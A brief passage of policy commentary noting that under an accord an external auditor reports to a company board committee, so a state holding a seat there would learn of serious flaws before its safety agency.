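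Under the accord, the external auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the government has no automatic right to the findings. If the state had a director on that committee, it would learn of a serious flaw as a shareholder, perhaps weeks before its safety agency did.
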